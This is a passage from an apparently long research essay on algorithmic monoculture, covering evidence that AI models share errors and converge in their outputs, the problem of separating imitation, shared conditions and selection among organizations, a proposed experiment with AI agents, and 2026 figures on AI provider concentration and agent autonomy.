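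One pair of models suggests that undisclosed connections could lead models to make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Chance can't explain that much agreement, and similar training data alone probably can't either.

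Shared errors matter most when many organizations choose among the same people or products. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the standard theory of the subject, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagined two firms hiring from one pool of candidates. Each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had ranked the candidates independently, its first choice would often still be available. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse candidates than if neither had used it.

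Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this with real résumés. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

Some applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful recruiters working separately would also have rejected many of them, so shared mistakes can't explain all of the 20%. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

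### Forecasts from three companies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that people had already forecast on the site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but dropping the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlations. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and gives 0.1–0.3 as the typical range of correlations among human forecasters.

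The correlations are less striking than they look, because of how Spiro defined an error. It was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to say 40% or 60%, and the events happen half the time. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of:

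$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01}\approx 0.96$$

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.01 is the variance of each person's forecasts. A fairer test would compare the models with independent forecasters who were just as accurate. The human range would be a good basis for comparison only if researchers had calculated it in the same way.

All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would still have produced an overestimate.

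### Whether models are growing more alike

Models could be similar today without having become more similar over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether similarity changed across 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real users and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the answers of models that different companies released at around the same time.

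On the task about unusual uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 means the same overall meaning. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward whichever model represented each company. The larger fall is surprising because that task explicitly asked for originality. But Patel and colleagues converted each model's whole list of uses into one set of numbers, so two lists might have looked alike because they covered similar topics, even if few of the individual uses matched.

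*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compares five families of open models on 25 measures of content and form, using one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026.

| Measure | Change in distance between different models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning of the whole answer | 10% smaller |
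| Content compared sentence by sentence | 10% larger |
| Use of lists | 40% smaller |
| Length of the answer | 32% larger |
| Type of closing line | 169% larger |

Their result for overall meaning agrees with Patel and colleagues' finding. But different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed detectably. Over the same period, a single model's repeated answers to the same request became more alike on 17 of 22. The sentence-by-sentence measure also matched people's judgments of similar meaning somewhat better than the overall measure did (correlations of 0.61 and 0.42), though the comparison used only 90 pairs of answers.

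A widely cited result has also turned out to be less general than it seemed. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that the answers formed just two main clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested newer models on 12 topics and found more than two clusters for each.

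Models from different companies may be converging on the gist of what they write, but probably not on the details. None of these studies tracked what agents chose or did. Two shopping agents could write similar explanations but buy different things, or buy the same thing and explain it differently.

### Agreement when it pays, and when difference pays

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied choices directly. They asked 301 Americans and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward if their answer matched that of another participant of the same kind, and in the third, they earned one if it didn't. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, with no memory of its other answers, for a total of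 28,800 answers.

The design separates two sources of similarity. Ballestero and colleagues use *primary* algorithmic monoculture to mean agreement that occurs without any reward for it, and *strategic* algorithmic monoculture to mean agreement that agents raise or lower because of a reward. The table shows the agreement rates, averaged over 12 questions.

| Condition | People | Different models | Copies of one model |
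|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 9% | 27% |

Two copies of a model would agree 58% of the time if, for example, the model answered "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30% of the time, since $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. On questions without a reward, models gave an average of about 5 different answers per question, compared with about 32 in an equally large sample of people.

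Comparing copies of a model with different people exaggerates the difference, however, because two copies are more like one person answering twice. It is better to compare different people with different models, whose baseline rates are 14% and 37%. That gap is still large, and it arose without any contact, competition or reward.

Both people and models responded to the rewards. Models rarely named the number 1 when they could give any positive number, but 79% of their answers were 1 when they were rewarded for matching. They apparently looked for an answer that another agent would also find obvious. Only the models that could earn a reward were also asked to think thoroughly. The extra thinking might have changed their answers by itself, but it doesn't explain why agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded.

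When the task rewarded difference, copies of the same model did much worse than people. Their agreement still fell from 58% to 27%, so Ezaki and colleagues go too far in describing the models as staying about as similar. Different models cut their agreement from 37% to 9%, and people cut theirs from 14% to 3.5%, both to about a quarter of the baseline. Different models therefore adjusted as well as people in proportion, and ended up with more matches because they began with more.

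Two copies of an agent that get the same instructions and never choose at random will always give the same answer, even if both try to differ. For example, both may decide that "Paris" is too obvious and pick the same obscure town. They can avoid this by choosing at random. Two agents that each picked a month at random would match only 8% of the time.

Ballestero and colleagues found that the models could do this when told how. The researchers asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement fell to 12% between copies of the same model and to 4% between different models, close to the human rate. The models evidently knew enough cities and colours, but most didn't randomize well enough when they had to find their own method.

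Other changes helped less. A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its word choices are. The highest setting reduced agreement somewhat, but the reduction was not statistically clear, and copies were still worse than people at differing from each other. Telling models that they were playing against an exact copy had little effect on average, though it helped those that don't reason step by step before answering. Giving the agents the ages, jobs and other characteristics of real participants made them behave more like people, but a large gap remained.

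Individual models also varied widely around the averages. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Choosing a different model is therefore one way operators can reduce crowding. But naming a colour is much simpler than choosing a supplier, and an agent at work would usually have better reasons to prefer an option than its being the obvious answer.

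### What ten forecasters are worth

Adding forecasters helps less when they share errors, as with Ross and colleagues' traders. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using copies of a small Llama model that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70.

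Suppose there are $N$ forecasters whose errors all have the same variance, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The formula for the traders also gives the variance of the forecasters' average error. Setting that equal to the variance for a smaller group of independent forecasters gives the number of independent forecasters that the correlated group is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

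With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.70, this is $10/(1+9\times0.70)=10/7.3$, or about 1.4.

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A hundred are worth | The most any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit is $1/\rho$, so after the first few copies an operator gains almost nothing by adding more. In the experiment, markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66–70% of the time, and a single agent was right 70%. Pairs of models from four different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, which is more than ten copies of one model would provide.

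The correlation of 0.70 may partly reflect agents influencing one another, because each could see the current market price before it traded. When copies of the same Llama model answered separately, the correlation was 0.59, which would make ten of them worth about 1.6 independent ones. The questions also came from a test built around common misconceptions, where models may be especially likely to share errors. Traders who have won more money can bet more, so a market doesn't simply average its traders' opinions. Begin and colleagues therefore present the formula as an approximation, though it would predict the flat accuracy they observed.

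### Data or tuning?

If preference tuning makes models alike, developers could try tuning them for variety, but if the training data is the cause, the problem is harder to fix because developers have only one public internet to draw on. Begin and colleagues tried to find out which is responsible by comparing the same models before and after preference tuning.

| Model | Correlation between copies' errors before | After |
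|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, smaller version | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tülu 3, larger version | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A Llama 3 model tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 |

In each case, the two versions differed by the preference tuning step, so tuning very likely caused the rise. The Princeton result is weaker evidence because that model was right only 54% of the time before tuning. Its errors at that stage were mostly guesses, so there was little reason for them to match.

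However, the table compares copies of a model with one another. A model that becomes more decisive will repeat its answers more often, including its wrong ones. With no randomness, the correlation between copies would be 1, whatever data the developer had used. In this experiment, adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. The results therefore show that preference tuning makes a model more consistent with itself, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike. The paper's claim that better-aligned models lead to more uniform markets goes too far.

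Qiu and colleagues come closer to testing that. They followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through the same stages of tuning and measured the distance between them. The distance in overall meaning fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also grew closer in wording and sentence-by-sentence content, but some differences in form widened, such as whether they used headings and how they began and ended an answer. The Allen Institute for AI developed both sets of models and may have tuned them towards similar preferences, so models from rival companies might converge less.

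The evidence for shared data is more indirect. Begin and colleagues think the correlation of 0.40 between different model families probably comes from knowledge that all such models share. But every model in that comparison had also been tuned, so the figure can't separate the effect of shared knowledge from that of tuning. Spiro found that the models' errors varied by topic much as human forecasters' errors did before ChatGPT existed, which would make sense if the models had learned the bias from what people wrote. However, this result is based on only five topics.

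There is good evidence that preference tuning raises agreement among copies of one model. For models from different companies, tuning and shared data are both plausible causes of agreement, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Researchers could test this by training two base models on different text and tuning each in the same two ways. If models with the same tuning agreed more than models with the same data, tuning would be the stronger influence. Hidden distillation could still make the result hard to interpret if both sets of data contained a third model's answers.

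### When each person writes the instructions

Agents that share a model don't always produce uniform results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) set up a marketplace in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained for them. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the outcomes varied more than when people bargained with one another directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the outcomes still varied considerably depending on whom the agent represented.

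This is compatible with Ballestero and colleagues' results, because they gave every copy of a model the same instructions. In the marketplace, each person wrote their own, and Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment suggests that even small differences in wording can matter. But the variety isn't necessarily what the users wanted. Some of it may have come from accidents of phrasing, or from some people being better at writing instructions.

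Varied outcomes also don't rule out a shared habit. If every seller's agent conceded too early, prices would be low throughout the market but could still differ widely between sales. An observer who measured only the spread of prices would miss the habit.

Much therefore depends on how operators write their instructions. If most of them start from the same template, they will lose some of the variety that people in the marketplace introduced. Stating different priorities within the template may not restore that variety, as the first day of Ezaki and colleagues' freight market showed.

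## How the mechanisms can be told apart, and how strong each is among organizations

Copying can't explain the first-day agreement in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market, because no agent had yet seen another's choice. Researchers can rarely observe organizations before they have had contact with one another. A city's hospitals, for example, have usually competed for patients, answered to the same insurers and hired one another's managers for decades before anyone measures how alike they are.

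### Why similar conduct doesn't reveal its cause

In an example from the sociologist Max Weber, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time when a shower begins, reacting to the rain rather than to one another. An observer who couldn't see the rain might think umbrella use was spreading from person to person.

The economist Charles Manski gave a more general form of the difficulty, the *reflection problem*, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). An organization may behave like its peers because of what they do, because of what they are like, or because of conditions they all share. A simplified version of the model is:

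$$y_i=a+b\,\bar y_g+c\,\bar z_g+d\,s_g+e\,z_i+u_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the conduct of organization $i$, and $z_i$ is a trait of the organization that affects its conduct. The group's average conduct is $\bar y_g$, its average trait is $\bar z_g$, and the conditions it shares are $s_g$. Everything else that affects conduct is included in $u_i$. The effect of peers' conduct is $b$, the effect of their traits is $c$, and the effect of shared conditions is $d$.

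The trouble is that the group's average conduct depends on the other terms. If we average the equation over the group, solve for $\bar y_g$ and put the result back, we get:

$$y_i=\frac{a}{1-b}+\frac{c+be}{1-b}\,\bar z_g+\frac{d}{1-b}\,s_g+e\,z_i+u_i$$

Peers' conduct no longer appears in the equation. The data can determine four numbers, one for each term before $u_i$, but there are five unknowns, so many different combinations of their values fit the data.

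Suppose $y$ is how many months' cash a charity holds and $z$ is how risky its income is, on a scale from 0 to 10. In data from many cities, a charity holds 0.4 months more cash for each extra point of its own risk, and a further 0.4 months for each extra point of average risk in its city. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

| Explanation | How it works | Extra months of cash per point of the city's average risk |
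|---|---|---|
| Peers' conduct | Charities match half of any rise in the average reserve ($b=0.5$) | 0.4 |
| Peers' traits | A charity saves more if its neighbours might fail and leave it with their clients ($c=0.4$) | 0.4 |
| Shared conditions | Funders in riskier cities require larger reserves | 0.4 |

The explanations differ in whether a change at some organizations would spread to others. If a donor paid half of a city's charities to hold an extra month's cash, the other half would add about ten days' worth under the first explanation and nothing under the other two.

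More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a million charities would fit the three explanations as well as a hundred did. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) separates this kind of problem from statistical uncertainty by asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Finding out what the funders require could show that the third explanation holds, but wouldn't distinguish between the first two.

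The equation also assumes that the researcher knows which group people compare themselves with. Manski (1991), in a working-paper version of the article, shows that data on behaviour alone can't reveal this. That is a problem for research on organizations, because a nonprofit hospital might compare itself with other nonprofits, other hospitals nearby or famous teaching hospitals elsewhere. Leiter's results changed a good deal when he compared organizations by industry instead of legal form.

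Even if a hospital clearly responds to its neighbours, it may do so for several reasons. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) distinguishes effects on what agents can do, what they expect and what they want. A nonprofit might open a heart unit after a rival does because the rival took some of its income, because the rival's success showed that heart surgery is profitable, or because it wants to look like a serious hospital. Only the last two are imitation, but a list of opening dates would look the same in all three cases.

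### Doctors and a heavily advertised drug

*Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, was long a standard example of a practice spreading by personal contact. It followed doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) found that the study had left out an outside influence on all the doctors, similar to the rain in Weber's example that leads people to open their umbrellas at the same time.

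Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, launched it in November 1953. Its first-year budget allowed for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, and the company also advertised heavily in journals and sent out sales representatives. Doctors had little reason to hesitate, because tetracycline resembled antibiotics they already used, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same.

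Van den Bulte and Lilien analysed 121 of the doctors over 17 months, and 105 of them had prescribed the drug by the end. They estimated how a doctor's chance of starting in a given month depended on how many relevant colleagues had already started. They defined relevant colleagues in two ways, as those with whom a doctor discussed cases or sought advice, and as those with similar contacts, who might be rivals for status. The sociologist Ronald Burt had his own measure of each, which brought the total to four.

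The table shows the odds that a doctor would start prescribing if all relevant colleagues had done so, divided by the odds if none had. A value of 1 means no effect. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Measure of exposure to colleagues | Advertising left out | Advertising included |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and discussion partners | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Advice and discussion partners, Burt's measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
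| Doctors with similar contacts | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Doctors with similar contacts, Burt's measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Three of the four effects in the first column are significant at the 1% level, and the fourth only at the 10% level. None in the second column is significant. A model that included advertising but no effect of colleagues fitted the data about as well as the models that included both.

This doesn't prove that advertising was the cause. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three magazines, so their measure was the same for every doctor in a given month. Advertising also rose over the same months as the number of prescribers, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between Lederle's advertising and the exposure measures. The effect of anything else that grew over that period, including general talk about the drug, could have been credited to advertising.

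Comparing doctors within the same month avoids this difficulty, because they all faced the same advertising. According to Van den Bulte and Lilien, two earlier reanalyses and their own all found that doctors with more contacts who prescribed the drug were not detectably more likely to start prescribing it than others in the same month. But a later reanalysis that accounted for conditions shared by doctors in the same city and month found that contacts did matter, and it disputed the effect of advertising.

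The doctors' accounts are mixed too. When asked what had first influenced them, 57% credited sales representatives and 7% credited colleagues. But colleagues were the most common last source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for sales representatives. Advertising may have made doctors aware of tetracycline while colleagues helped some of them decide, and Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model could miss such an effect. These data are therefore poor evidence for contagion, but they don't rule it out.

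Other research suggests that doctors do sometimes influence one another. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found this influence among doctors in Manhattan, even after accounting for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. The effect was fairly modest, adding about 11% to the effect of marketing. In *Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi (2011) try to separate learning about a product from following a norm.

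### Measures that fit more than one mechanism

Research on organizations has a similar measurement problem. In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined 160 articles that cited DiMaggio and Powell's paper. Only 26 tried to measure coercive, mimetic or normative isomorphism, and the measures used for one mechanism could have been used for another.

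For example, researchers often test whether a company adopts a policy after sharing a director with a company that already has it. The company may have imitated a policy it learned about from the director. But companies sometimes give board seats to people from the organizations they depend on, so the shared director may also be a sign of pressure. Or both companies may have chosen directors from the same profession.

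*The Typical Tools for the Job* (Schneiberg and Clemens, 2006) finds the same ambiguity in many measures of how organizations are connected to their field. A company that belongs to a personnel association is more likely to adopt certain personnel policies, but this could be because the association spreads professional norms, because members copy one another, or because members fear looking deficient. The paper concludes that research has documented the influence of fields on organizations well but has been less successful at identifying how that influence works.

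Counting earlier adopters is an especially common way to measure imitation. If organizations become more likely to adopt a practice as more of them have it, researchers may infer copying. But many other things that could encourage adoption also grow over time, such as legal pressure, the supply of trained staff and the quality of the practice. Haunschild and Miner, who studied how companies choose investment banks, themselves raised this concern.

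The shape of the adoption curve doesn't show which mechanism is at work either. Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as the spread of an infection does. But suppose the price of an accounting system falls by the same amount every year, and most charities are willing to pay a middling price, while a few would pay much more and a few much less. Few will buy at first, many in the middle years and few at the end, even if no charity knows what any other has bought.

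A better measure, which researchers rarely have, would record which organizations a manager actually watches. Schneiberg and Clemens expect it would weaken or remove the apparent effect of belonging to the same category, such as liberal arts colleges.

### How strong the measured effects are

Despite these problems, the sizes of the measured effects are useful to know. In the working paper *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) combined 234 correlations from 51 studies. Of these correlations, 184 linked one of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures to similarity, and the other 50 linked similarity to performance. Heugens and Lander separated similarity in policies from similarity in structure.

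| | Coercion | Imitation | Shared professional norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correlations | 56 | 89 | 39 |
| Average correlation with similarity | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Range expected in 80% of settings | −0.16 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Average for policies | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average for structure | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

All three overall averages are statistically distinguishable from zero but small. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in similarity.

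Heugens and Lander's averages don't support their claim that imitation is more strongly related to similarity than coercion or professional norms are. The average correlation is slightly higher for professional norms than for imitation, and the margins of error overlap. Imitation's correlation with similarity is more consistent, in that it is probably positive in most settings, whereas the correlations for coercion and professional norms could be negative in some. Schneiberg and Clemens mention one such case, in which stronger regulation and professional influence seem to have widened the differences between public, for-profit and nonprofit hospitals that offered psychiatric care.

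The overall averages also depend heavily on which studies were largest. Coercion has the highest average for policies and the lowest for structure. It ranks last overall because studies of structure supplied about two-thirds of the observations, though only a quarter of the correlations. Coercion could have ranked first with a different mix of studies.

Similarly, about 97% of the observations on imitation come from tests of whether organizations adopt policies that many others have already adopted, so the average for imitation mostly reflects this measure. Of the measures of imitation, it is also the one for which rising legal pressure or falling prices could most easily produce the same result without any imitation. The correlation for copying policies that had worked well for others was close to zero.

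The largest average correlation for any single measure was 0.31, between managers' credentials and similar policies. This gives some support to the idea that shared training matters, but it rests on only seven correlations. Professional networks averaged 0.08 across 28 correlations.

Two patterns suggest that even these small effects may be overestimates. Studies that observed organizations at one time reported correlations about 0.11 higher than studies that followed them over time, a difference larger than any of the three overall averages. Heugens and Lander suggest that organizations may grow alike in some periods and apart in others. Another explanation is that observing organizations only once makes it harder to separate peer influence from shared conditions. Later studies also reported larger effects, by about 0.007 a year, and Heugens and Lander suspect that findings against an established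 theory had become harder to publish.

On the other hand, a correlation can miss a powerful cause if the cause hardly varies. If every hospital in a sample answers to the same regulator, the regulator may make them all alike, but a correlation won't show this because the regulatory pressure is the same for all of them. This might be why Heugens and Lander found weaker correlations in health care than in most other sectors, even though Leiter found health care organizations especially similar.

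*Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, a 2009 journal article by the same two researchers, concludes that social structure has a "weak" influence on what organizations do, and that features of the field make the pressure to conform stronger or weaker. Where it differs from the working paper, the article should count for more because it is later and peer-reviewed. Its conclusion that the influence is weak also describes the 2007 figures better than the working paper's claim of strong support for imitation.

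The two papers differ mainly on performance. The working paper concludes that conformity improves an organization's reputation and public standing but not its practical results, while the 2009 article finds that it improves both. The 2009 finding again agrees better with the earlier figures, in which similarity had an average correlation of 0.24 with practical results and 0.18 with reputation and standing. The figure for practical results varied much more between studies, so conformity may well harm some organizations. It is also uncertain whether conformity causes success, since successful organizations may more easily afford the expected departments and audits.

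### The causes without a comparable figure

Heugens and Lander did not test instrumental pressure or selection as causes of similarity. They recognized that competition can make organizations alike, but set it aside to study institutional pressures. They did not treat a practice's usefulness to an organization's own goal as a separate cause. The weak correlations for the causes they did test don't imply that instrumental pressure is strong, because much of the remaining variation could come from poor measurement, local history or managers' preferences.

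One measure of coercion may include some instrumental pressure. Heugens and Lander count dependence on others' resources as coercive, and it had an average correlation of 0.21 with similar policies. A charity that adopts its funder's preferred accounting system is under pressure, but it complies because money is useful for its mission. Coercion and instrumental pressure are easier to separate when a practice is useful and nobody demands it, or when a funder demands a practice that brings the charity no benefit besides funding.

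A direct test would need to rate how useful a practice is to each organization. Cash reserves are a reasonable candidate, because a charity that relies on one annual appeal needs them more than a charity with a steady endowment. If the organizations with greater need held larger reserves, among charities, theatres and clinics alike, that would be evidence of instrumental pressure, after allowing for funders' rules, local habits and managers' training. But this method would miss anything that every organization needs to the same degree. Staying in existence might be the most widely shared means of all and still have zero correlation with similarity, because the need for it doesn't vary, as with the common regulator.

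Drees and Heugens's correlations for alliances and similar arrangements are about as small, but they don't help rank the mechanisms because they measure how organizations secure resources, not how alike organizations are.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Manski recommended controlled experiments as one way to make progress on such questions. Researchers cannot rerun a hospital's last ten years with a new mission and its rivals hidden from it, but they can do something close to this with AI agents.

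A researcher could extend the earlier test with expiring credits to all five mechanisms. Suppose groups of 20 agents may save some of the computing credits they need for their work. The researcher sets five conditions independently:

- *Goal*: all 20 agents have the same task, or they have unrelated tasks.
- *Model family*: all run on one developer's model, or on models from several developers.
- *Contact*: each agent sees the others' balances, or only its own.
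- *Market*: each agent works in its own copy of the market, or all share one in which copies of the most successful agents regularly replace the least successful.
- *Usefulness*: unspent credits carry over to the next day, or expire at midnight, and the agents know which.

Testing for coercion requires a sixth condition, a rule that agents must keep a minimum balance, which the researcher can impose or leave out. The table shows whether agents would be expected to keep saving if a given mechanism were the only cause.

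| Only cause of saving | Goals differ | Model families differ | Balances are hidden | No agent is replaced | Credits expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental pressure | Yes, if savings help with each goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they stop once they understand |
| Selection | Yes, if savers do better whatever their goal | Yes, among the survivors | Yes | No, saving never becomes common | Only until non-savers replace them |
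| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the rule lasts |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes, within each group | No | Yes | Perhaps, while others are still saving |
| Shared training | Yes | Only in some families | Yes | Yes | Yes, out of habit |

Any of the five mechanisms can make agents with different goals behave alike, so telling the mechanisms apart requires changing conditions other than the goals. If agents imitate one another, groups with the same models and tasks may also settle on different habits, as the charities in two cities did, but the table can't show this.

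The researcher should record how much agents save as well as how often they agree. If all 20 agents save when credits carry over and none save when credits expire, the agreement rate is 100% in both cases, even though their behavior has reversed.

Testing for contact needs particular care because of the reflection problem. If agents see one another's real balances, those balances still depend on the peers' models and on the shared market. The researcher can avoid this by sometimes showing agents invented balances, chosen at random, so that their peers' apparent conduct varies while everything else stays the same. An agent that saves more when it sees high balances must then be responding to the balances themselves, though perhaps because it takes them as evidence that saving is useful.

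Agents in a shared market can also adapt to prices, which isn't selection. The researcher can separate adaptation from selection with the same calculation as for the hospitals that closed their psychiatric units. It would also help to include a shared market in which no agent is ever replaced.

Six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations. With 30 groups for each combination, the experiment would need 1,920 groups, or 38,400 agents at the start. That is large but reasonable, and the experiment could detect fairly small effects. A study of organizations needs nearly 800 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and many fields have fewer organizations than that.

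Two experiments have already used parts of this design. *Instrumental Choices* compared a useful shortcut with a useless one, and Ballestero and colleagues varied the reward for matching among agents that had no contact. Neither experiment let agents see one another's choices or replaced the less successful agents.

Shared training would be the hardest cause to remove, because models from different developers have learned from much of the same text. If every model family saved credits even when they expired, the habit might come from that text. The families might also have all learned from it that saving is prudent, even if they saved only when it was useful. Saving would still be instrumental in that case, because it would depend on being useful, but the experiment couldn't show whether models trained on very different text would reason the same way.

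The settings would also affect which mechanism looked strongest. Selection would look powerful if the researcher replaced half of the agents every day, but negligible if the researcher replaced only one a month. To estimate how much each mechanism matters in a real market, the researcher would need to know how often operators replace their agents, how much the agents can see of one another, and how many share a model.

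## Which mechanism to expect among deployed AI agents

Figures published in 2026 give a rough idea of how many deployed agents share a model, how often operators change models and how much agents see of one another. Much of the data comes from companies that sell the agents, and it covers coding better than other work.

### How concentrated the providers are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, though Chinese developers used their own models. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between providers.

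Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units of use, such as two dollars of spending, went to the same provider.

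The result depends on what one counts, as shown by figures from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The first two HHI values can be calculated from the published shares.

| Measure | Source | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on language models, 2025 | *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* | 40% (Anthropic) | At least 2,770 |
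| Worldwide revenue, early 2026 | Counterpoint Research | 31% (Anthropic) | About 2,070 |
| Language model services, early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 |
| Use through OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Akimitsu | 19% | About 1,150 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so its customers may shop around more than most. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that even there, a few providers dominate programming, translation, legal and health-related use. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was 4,558 for language model services in early 2023, and that market has since become much less concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds concentration rising, but it counts business relationships, not sales or use.

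Coding agents may be more concentrated than the market as a whole. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes half of one set of agent-made commits (saved changes to code) to Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's share of all agent commits must be lower, because that set is too small to include the 1.1 million commits the paper also found from GitHub Copilot's agent.

Concentration among providers may explain less of the similarity than one would expect. Suppose $h$ is the chance that two agents have the same provider, and treat agents with the same provider as copies of one model. On Ballestero and colleagues' naming questions, copies agreed 58% of the time and different models 37%. The expected agreement rate is then:

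$$A=0.58h+0.37(1-h)=0.37+0.21h$$

This gives about 39% for the least concentrated market in the table and 43% for the most concentrated. If no two agents had the same provider, the rate would still be 37%, compared with 14% for people. On questions like these, most of the extra agreement comes from similarities between rival companies' models. Agreement on real tasks will differ, but the formula probably overstates the effect of concentration, because each provider sells several models.

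### Time, memory, money and contact

In early 2026, most agents worked alone only briefly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before Claude Code finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Of the actions customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified these actions, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system.

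People also give agents much larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that a quarter of sampled individual users had asked its Codex agent at least once for something that an AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. These estimates don't measure how long the agent ran.

Some agents keep a lot between tasks. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, starts each session by reading its logs from that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Its memory files also grow over time. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes digital wallets that let such agents make payments.

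The sums are still small. Between May 2025 and April 2026, x402, a system for payments between programs, handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* and Forkast. The operator usually owns the money and accounts, so an agent may own nothing even if it spends freely.

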